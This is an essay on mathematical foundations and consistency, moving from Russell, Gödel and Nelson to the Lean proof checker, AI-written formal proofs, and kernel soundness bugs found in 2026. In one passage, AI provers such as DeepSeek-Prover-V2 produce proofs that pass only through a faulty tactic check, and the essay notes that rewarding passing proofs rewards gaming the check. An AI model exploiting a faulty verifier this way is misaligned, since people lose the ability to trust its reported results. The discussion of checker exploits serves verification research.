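Russell had hoped to derive mathematics from principles that nobody could doubt, but found he needed axioms that were not self-evident. By 1907 he thought that people believe such axioms because their consequences are true, much as they believe laws of nature because of what they observe. Gödel agreed, and compared mathematical intuition to perception. The axiom of choice, for example, has the plausible consequence that, given any two sets, either they are the same size or one is larger. It also implies that a solid ball can be divided into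 finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone using Russell's method has to weigh these consequences against each other.

Ash and Clarke-Doane object that scientists mostly agree on their observations, whereas mathematicians agree less on their intuitions. Physicists who believe in dark matter and those who would rather change the law of gravity agree on the telescope observations. Almost everything in the foundations of mathematics is disputed. Hermann Weyl rejected the principle that every bounded, non-empty set of real numbers has a least upper bound, and Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has a successor. Set theorists disagree about whether every set belongs to Gödel's L. Counting opinions doesn't help much, because people's intuitions often depend on where and with whom they studied.

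This is a good objection to using intuition to show that the axioms are true, but it has less force against trusting their consistency, which requires much less. A mathematician who finds the axiom of choice absurd can accept Gödel's proof that it adds no new contradictions. People with different intuitions can also agree on whether anyone has published a contradiction in ZFC. But the objection does weaken the support that the staged picture provides. Someone who finds the picture unconvincing has less reason to start out confident in ZFC, and may therefore draw a weaker conclusion from the same record.

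### Nelson's doubts about arithmetic

Nelson thought the trouble lay deeper than set theory, in PA's principle of induction. If a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. This seems harmless for numbers that one can reach by counting. But induction also proves that the product 2 × 2 × … × 2 with y factors is a number for every y, and reaching that number from 0 by adding 1 takes 2ʸ steps. Nelson argued that calling this many steps finite is circular, because 2ʸ is one of the numbers whose existence is in question.

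He made the point precise by adding a new term, "counting number", to PA, with the rules that 0 is a counting number and that the successor of any counting number is also one. The extended theory cannot prove that every number is a counting number, because PA's induction applies only to formulas in its original language. A number x is "additionable" if adding x to any counting number gives a counting number. If x and y are additionable, so is x + y, because adding x + y is the same as adding x and then y. A similar definition works for multiplication, but the method fails for exponentiation. PA therefore assumes more than is obvious from counting, but this does not imply that it is inconsistent.

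Nelson also regarded Gödel's second theorem as a warning sign, because he took its straightforward meaning to be that PA may be inconsistent, but this seems to get the evidence backwards. A theory as strong as PA proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent, so it is very slight evidence for PA's consistency that nobody has derived it within PA. The theorem rules out a reassuring proof of consistency within PA, but it doesn't make a contradiction more likely.

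In September 2011 Nelson announced that he had proved PA inconsistent. If he had been right, ZFC would have been inconsistent too, because it proves every theorem of PA. Terence Tao and Daniel Tausk independently found an error, and Nelson withdrew the claim within a week. The episode is modest evidence for consistency, because an expert had spent many years searching for a contradiction, and most mathematicians never look for one. It also illustrates the value of a shared standard of proof, since Nelson and his critics could agree that his argument failed even though they disagreed about whether the infinite collection of all numbers exists.

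### A machine that looks for a contradiction

The consistency of a theory also has observable consequences. The dialogue *Second-Order Logic* describes a machine that searches all the proofs in PA for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. Yudkowsky was considering which logic an artificial agent should use, and such an agent might want to predict what the machine will do.

An agent that reasons only from the axioms of PA cannot prove that the machine runs forever, because that would amount to proving that PA is consistent. The axioms are also true in "nonstandard" number systems, which contain extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these the machine halts, but only after a nonstandard number of steps, which nobody could observe. An agent that accepts ZF can prove that PA is consistent, and so that the machine never halts. The stronger theory thus yields a definite prediction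 about a physical object, and the machine would refute that prediction by stopping.

One speaker in the dialogue prefers second-order logic, which can generalize about all properties of numbers and so excludes the nonstandard systems. The other replies that no computable rules can derive everything that follows in second-order logic, and that first-order set theory proves more about numbers than the usual rules of second-order arithmetic do. The first speaker then asks about a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF. An agent using ZF has as much trouble predicting what this machine will do as an agent using PA had with the first machine, and moving to a stronger theory only raises the same question about that theory.

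This advantage of strong axioms isn't limited to catching errors. Even a deductively omniscient reasoner that accepted only PA couldn't rule out that the machine halts. But the prediction is only as reliable as ZF. If ZF were inconsistent, it would prove both that the machine halts and that it doesn't. An agent could also become fairly confident that the machine won't halt by watching it run for years, without adopting any set theory. ZF provides a reason for that confidence that doesn't depend on how long the machine has been running.

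### Using a system and endorsing it

An agent that relies on ZF's prediction presumably also believes that ZF is consistent, but it cannot derive this belief from ZF. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, distinguishes simple belief in a system from reflective belief. Simple belief means accepting what the system explicitly claims, and reflective belief means accepting the further claims that would justify it. For ZFC, simple belief covers the axioms and theorems, while reflective belief includes the claim that ZFC is consistent. Someone who argues that set theory is the ultimate foundation of rational thought therefore has to use principles that go beyond set theory.

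Adding "ZFC is consistent" as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the extended system cannot prove its own consistency either. People eventually have to rely on a system they have not justified from within, however good they are at deduction.

Demski thinks that people who seriously doubted a system's consistency would not use it. That is mostly right about consistency, but people do use axioms that they don't believe to be true. Ash and Clarke-Doane quote Pierre Cartier's report that Pierre Deligne uses the axiom of choice for convenience without believing in it. Deligne can do this without adding any risk of contradiction because of Gödel's relative consistency proof. Maddy likewise sees no harm in a mathematician working entirely within L, as long as results that depend on the assumption that every set is in L are labelled as such. Such a person trusts the system's consistency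 without endorsing it as a description of all sets.

### Mathematicians who never consult the axioms

Most mathematicians never consult the axioms of ZFC, so it may seem odd to say that they need them. They usually believe that a formal proof of a theorem exists because the ordinary proof has convinced them. Ash and Clarke-Doane describe a division of labour in which topologists rely on other topologists to check a proof, consult outside experts if someone questions a background assumption, and turn to logicians only as a last resort.

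Chow replies that nobody has to formalize a proof, but set theory is available if someone asks for a formal version. Similarly, most contracts never reach a court, but the parties write them knowing that they could. This is a fair answer about disputes, since it explains why mathematicians seldom stay divided over whether a theorem has been proved, even when they disagree about what numbers are. Ash and Clarke-Doane mention a possible exception, Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture in number theory. Kiran Kedlaya told them that a formal version might show that a correct proof exists without settling whether it was the one Mochizuki had in mind.

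Chow's reply is weaker for mistakes that nobody disputes because nobody has noticed them. Maddy recounts how Voevodsky, while lecturing in 1999–2000, discovered that a key lemma in one of his earlier papers was false. In 1998 someone had reported a counterexample to a result that he and a co-author published in 1989, but the subject was so complicated that he did not believe the counterexample until 2013. ZFC was available throughout, but it did not help because nobody had written out the proofs in enough detail to check them against the axioms.

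## The Lean proof checker and mathematics written by AI

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing proofs in enough detail to check them against axioms. Nobody had written out the proof of Voevodsky's lemma in that much detail. Definitions, theorems and proofs are all code, and compiling the code checks each proof. Lean's users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, which covers most of an undergraduate degree in mathematics and some research topics. Until recently people wrote nearly all of this code, but AI systems can now write it faster than anyone can read it.

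### How Lean checks a proof

Lean's logic, like the Calculus of Constructions, treats a proposition as the type of its proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks by fixed rules whether a given object belongs to a given type. Lean arranges types in levels so that no type belongs to itself, which blocks Girard's paradox.

People rarely write these objects directly. They use tactics, which are programs that search for proofs or fill in routine steps, and the kernel checks the result. The kernel should reject any proof that breaks the rules, even if it came from a tactic with errors or a language model that was guessing. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that once a proof has passed the kernel, nobody has to read it to know that it establishes its statement.

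A user who has no proof yet can write "sorry" in its place and continue. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the Riemann hypothesis is stated in Lean with "sorry" as its proof, and people can rigorously formalize results that depend on it. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem. For ordinary mathematics, the list contains at most three axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. Users can add others, but Rute (2025) warned on the Lean community's forum that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

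Even if the kernel applies Lean's axioms and rules correctly, they could be inconsistent. Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, derives their consistency from that of ZFC plus, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets formed before the corresponding stage satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. Carneiro studied an earlier version of Lean, but the current one uses nearly the same theory. A weaker assumption would not be enough, because for each n one can construct inside Lean a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. Trusting Lean's theory therefore means trusting slightly more than ZFC, so nobody should be more confident that it is consistent than that ZFC is.

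For many theorems, a proof guarantees truth as long as the theory is consistent. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, give the argument for any statement that every number passes some mechanical test. Suppose the theory proves such a statement but some number fails the test. Then the theory also proves, by a finite calculation, that this number fails, so the theory is inconsistent. Fermat's Last Theorem has this form, so if Lean's theory is consistent, a correct Lean proof of the theorem shows that it is true. For other kinds of statement, consistency is not enough. If PA is consistent, then so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent", even though that axiom is false.

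### What formalization has caught

Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem began in 2024. According to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, it has funding until September 2029. Buzzard took for granted most of the mathematics known by the 1980s, but some of that needed formalizing too. In 2024, while working on divided powers, which are operations that behave like xⁿ/n! in settings where one cannot divide by n!, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found that the argument for a key lemma in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby did not work. Crystalline cohomology, an important tool in number theory, depended on that lemma. Experts did not expect the theory to collapse, and Brian Conrad soon pointed out a different proof in a book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus.

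Mathematicians repaired the gap with an argument they already had, which gives some support to the commenter on Bessis's newsletter who thought that mathematical errors stay local. But the gap had been in the literature for almost 60 years, and people found it while trying to write out the proof for a machine.

Mathematicians have also used Lean to settle a question that referees found very hard. Randall Holmes had claimed since about 2010 that he could prove Quine's New Foundations consistent, but his proof was so intricate that few logicians could follow it. Sky Wilshaw, with Holmes's help, finished formalizing the difficult part in Lean in 2024. New Foundations is therefore consistent if Lean's theory is, and people can accept this without keeping the whole argument in mind.

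Formalization more often exposes omissions than errors. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a Lean library of about 30,000 lines on statistical learning theory. Over about 500 hours of supervised work, the human authors planned the proofs and divided them into lemmas, and an AI agent wrote the details. Textbooks in this field often leave out technical conditions, or treat a claim that holds with probability 1 as if it held everywhere. Some skip the step that extends a result from very smooth functions to the general case. The Lean version had to include the missing conditions and steps, and to distinguish the two kinds of claim.

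None of these cases shows how often published proofs are wrong. The weaker claim for foundations, that they make reasoning more reliable, depends on that rate. People often choose to formalize famous theorems whose proofs have already had many readers. Estimating the rate would require formalizing a random sample of papers as written, and an AI translator might spoil the estimate by repairing mistakes without reporting them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), a test of programs that translate informal proofs into Lean, guards against a similar problem when rewording proofs for the test. Its instructions are to preserve the original even where it is wrong.

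### Proofs too large for one reasoner

The Equational Theories Project provides better evidence that a proof checker helps people share results. Its participants began in September 2024 with 4,694 algebraic laws, such as x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and set out to determine which of them imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that the participants had answered all of them by April 2025. In earlier online collaborations, moderators read each contribution, which would have been impossible on this scale. In this project, anyone could submit a proof, including one that a program had found, and Lean checked it.

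About 8.2 million of the implications hold, but the participants had to prove only 10,657 of them directly. They derived the rest by symmetry and by chaining, since if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. One false implication could have led to thousands of others, so reliable checking mattered much more than it would for unrelated theorems.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI model Claude had written largely autonomously in 11 days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. Like people, these agents are bounded reasoners, and no single agent could manage the whole proof. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University,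 reports that early attempts failed because agents lost track of what they were doing and duplicated work. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents can reuse results from the tree without proving them again.

This supports the idea that groups of bounded reasoners need common axioms and rules, but the failed attempts also used Lean, so a common formal system was not enough. The agents succeeded only once they also had an organized record of what they had already proved.

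Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. The Next Web reports that Buzzard, who reviewed the new proof, said we learn nothing about mathematics from it but a great deal about what formalization can now do. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that the new proof attracted little attention.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such errors in five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, with about 10,000 problems including variants. Automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these a machine could verify that the problem was defective, for example by finding a counterexample. These figures do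 not give an error rate, because the variants overlap and some of the other warnings are false alarms.

Many of the warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so 2/0 is 0, and for natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. These conventions do not cause contradictions, because the usual laws of division and subtraction have conditions that exclude such cases. But someone who writes n − 1 and forgets that n could be 0 has stated a different theorem from the one they intended.

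A statement can also contain a hidden inconsistency. In an early version of a problem about repeating sequences, the assumption that N was the smallest period was written as "no number below N is a period". In Lean the whole numbers include 0, and every sequence repeats after a shift of 0, so the assumption was impossible. By explosion, any conclusion follows from it, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof that relied on this.

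Sometimes the informal problem is wrong before it is formalized. One problem about whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy contains the false claim that, if u = y − 2x, then x + u√3 is always a power of 2 + √3. The solution x = 0, y = 1 gives u = 1, so x + u√3 is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct expression is u + x√3, which here equals 1, the zeroth power.

Reviewers can also make mistakes about statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the Lean version of a linear algebra problem for omitting the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they say the result requires. The omission changes the problem, but the result is still true. The proof needs only the fact that every subspace has a complement, which follows from the axiom of choice, and Lean includes that axiom.

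The same limit applies when the premises are about the world. In *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an AI system learned the rules of simple games by playing them and expressed the rules in Lean. It then had to prove that two levels could not be won within a fixed number of actions. The kernel accepted a proof in all six runs, but in two of them the system had learned a rule incorrectly and proved a minimum number of actions higher than the real one. The levels could not be won within the allowed number, so the conclusion was true, but these two proofs gave no good reason to believe it. After being told that fewer actions were enough to win, the system corrected its rules and proved the right minimum.

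Philosophers' premises raise a similar problem. Nakamura (2026), in *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4*, examines Spinoza's claim that two substances cannot share an attribute. Michael Della Rocca had defended it using the principle of sufficient reason, which says that everything has an explanation. Nakamura expresses the relevant part of this principle as an axiom that distinct substances differ in at least one attribute. He then describes a world of four things in which all the axioms hold and two substances share an attribute, so the claim doesn't follow from the axioms. This is clear even without a computer, because two things can differ in one attribute and share another. Whether the result counts against Della Rocca's argument depends on whether the axiom captures what he meant, which Lean cannot check.

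### Faults in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The proof contained no "sorry", and the kernel accepted it, but it exploited a fault in the kernel. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers posted a repair an hour after he reported the fault. False is Lean's name for the absurd proposition, from which everything follows.

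This was one of several such faults that summer. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) credit Patrick Hulin with finding another with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) describe the one behind the Collatz proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more that he had found using the company's internal models. The notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) present the fixes for these three as the main ones in that release, but they had already appeared in August, in version 4.33.1 (2026). Each of these five faults could lead to a proof of False. The notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list at least three more faults of this kind, which the table leaves out.

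| First fixed in | Fault | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Some definitions could contain undefined variables | Comparator not affected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Some unused parts of definitions went unchecked | Comparator affected; nanoda accepted the Collatz proof because of a separate fault |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | Results of equality tests depended on earlier tests | Nanoda rejects the known false proofs |
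| 4.33.1, 21 August | The kernel could mistake a proposition for another kind of type | Nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably would not |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | A memory counter could overflow | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime not affected |

Comparator is the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, and nanoda and lean4lean are separately written kernels.

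The fault in the equality tests came from an attempt to save time. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never confirms a false equality, but it misses some true ones, so it can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c but fail to confirm that a equals c. The kernel grouped together expressions it had already found equal, so after the first two comparisons it would also confirm the third. A carefully constructed definition could exploit this difference to make the kernel accept two mismatched parts. Carneiro's thesis had already noted that the program's equality test falls short of the theory's in this way, but this was harmless without the stored groups.

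The fault concerning propositions is closer to logic. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. One proof that an even number exists might use 2 and another might use 4. Extracting the number from the proof would let one prove that 2 = 4, so the kernel must forbid it. The kernel should have rejected the input when it could not determine whether something was a proposition, but it treated it as not being one and allowed the extraction.

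These were faults in the program, not contradictions in Lean's theory. Checking the steps of a proof of False shows which kind of problem it is. If a step breaks the rules, the kernel should have rejected it, and repairing the kernel is enough. If every step follows the rules, the theory is inconsistent, as Frege's was, and even a perfect kernel would accept the proof. After a repair, people can rerun the kernel on all their existing proofs, and those that didn't depend on the fault will still pass. Frege had no comparable way to find out which of his theorems could still be proved without Law V.

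Checking a proof with two separate kernels reduces the risk, but by less than it would if the kernels failed independently. If they did, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, the chance of both accepting it would be 1 in a million. But Nanoda shared the mistake about propositions, and Kumar's proof exploited different faults in the two kernels at once. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* adds that people have found faults of this kind in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

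According to Lean's notes, the three faults from OpenAI matter only for proofs from untrusted sources, because they require deliberately constructed input. AI provers make it harder to tell which sources to trust. An older fault, outside the kernel, let a tactic report success without producing a properly checked proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover, depended on it. Presumably nobody intended this, but developers train such systems by rewarding proofs that pass, which also rewards any method of passing a faulty check.

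Even a perfect kernel would not protect people who look only at what appears on the screen. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof next to the marks that Lean displays for a correct one. The proof exploits a fault in a text-extraction function outside the kernel. The fault affects every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Anthropic used for its Fermat proof according to the reference list of *From Solvers to Research* (2026). This is a good reason to check Anthropic's proof again with a later version and a separate kernel, though it is not evidence against the proof.

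### OpenAI's manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Kang and Kim report that the press counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families at the time of release, and that OpenAI's list contained 719 on 9 October. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the results it had not formalized could have problems, and that it had not followed its fixed procedure for two results.

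Readers of a formalized manuscript mainly have to check that the formal statement is the right one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that an earlier OpenAI release listed twelve main statements, which a reader could check instead of 249 pages.

Checking a statement can still require expertise. One of the October results is that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. This region includes the number 1, where the function is infinite. A Lean version has to exclude that point or use the value Mathlib assigns there, about −0.98. That value is not zero, so the convention does not affect the result, but a reader has to know about it to be sure. OpenAI lists the review status of its catalogue of formal proofs as unchecked.

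The unformalized manuscripts need the same kind of refereeing as any other new paper, since Lean's existence does not make them more reliable. Several hundred manuscripts at once are also a lot of work for referees, who are bounded reasoners too.

Most of the 4,000 problems apparently led to no manuscript, which is hard to interpret. Kang and Kim prove that better AI cannot remove this difficulty. Suppose a program searches for a proof of any sentence it receives, stops after a time limit that it can calculate, and reports success only if a correct checker accepts the proof. If it failed on only finitely many provable sentences, adding a list of those sentences would produce a program that correctly decides whether any given sentence has a proof. No program can do this for a consistent system that contains basic arithmetic, so the original program must fail on infinitely many provable sentences,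 however good its guesses are.

A failed search for a contradiction can be evidence of consistency if the search had a good chance of succeeding, although Kang and Kim count only a proof as assurance. In the summer of 2026, people and AI systems searched hard for proofs of False in Lean. Either a contradiction in Lean's theory or a fault in the program could have produced one, but all the faults that Lean's release notes report were in the program. This is only weak evidence that the theory is consistent, because people who search a program for faults are not necessarily looking for contradictions in its axioms.
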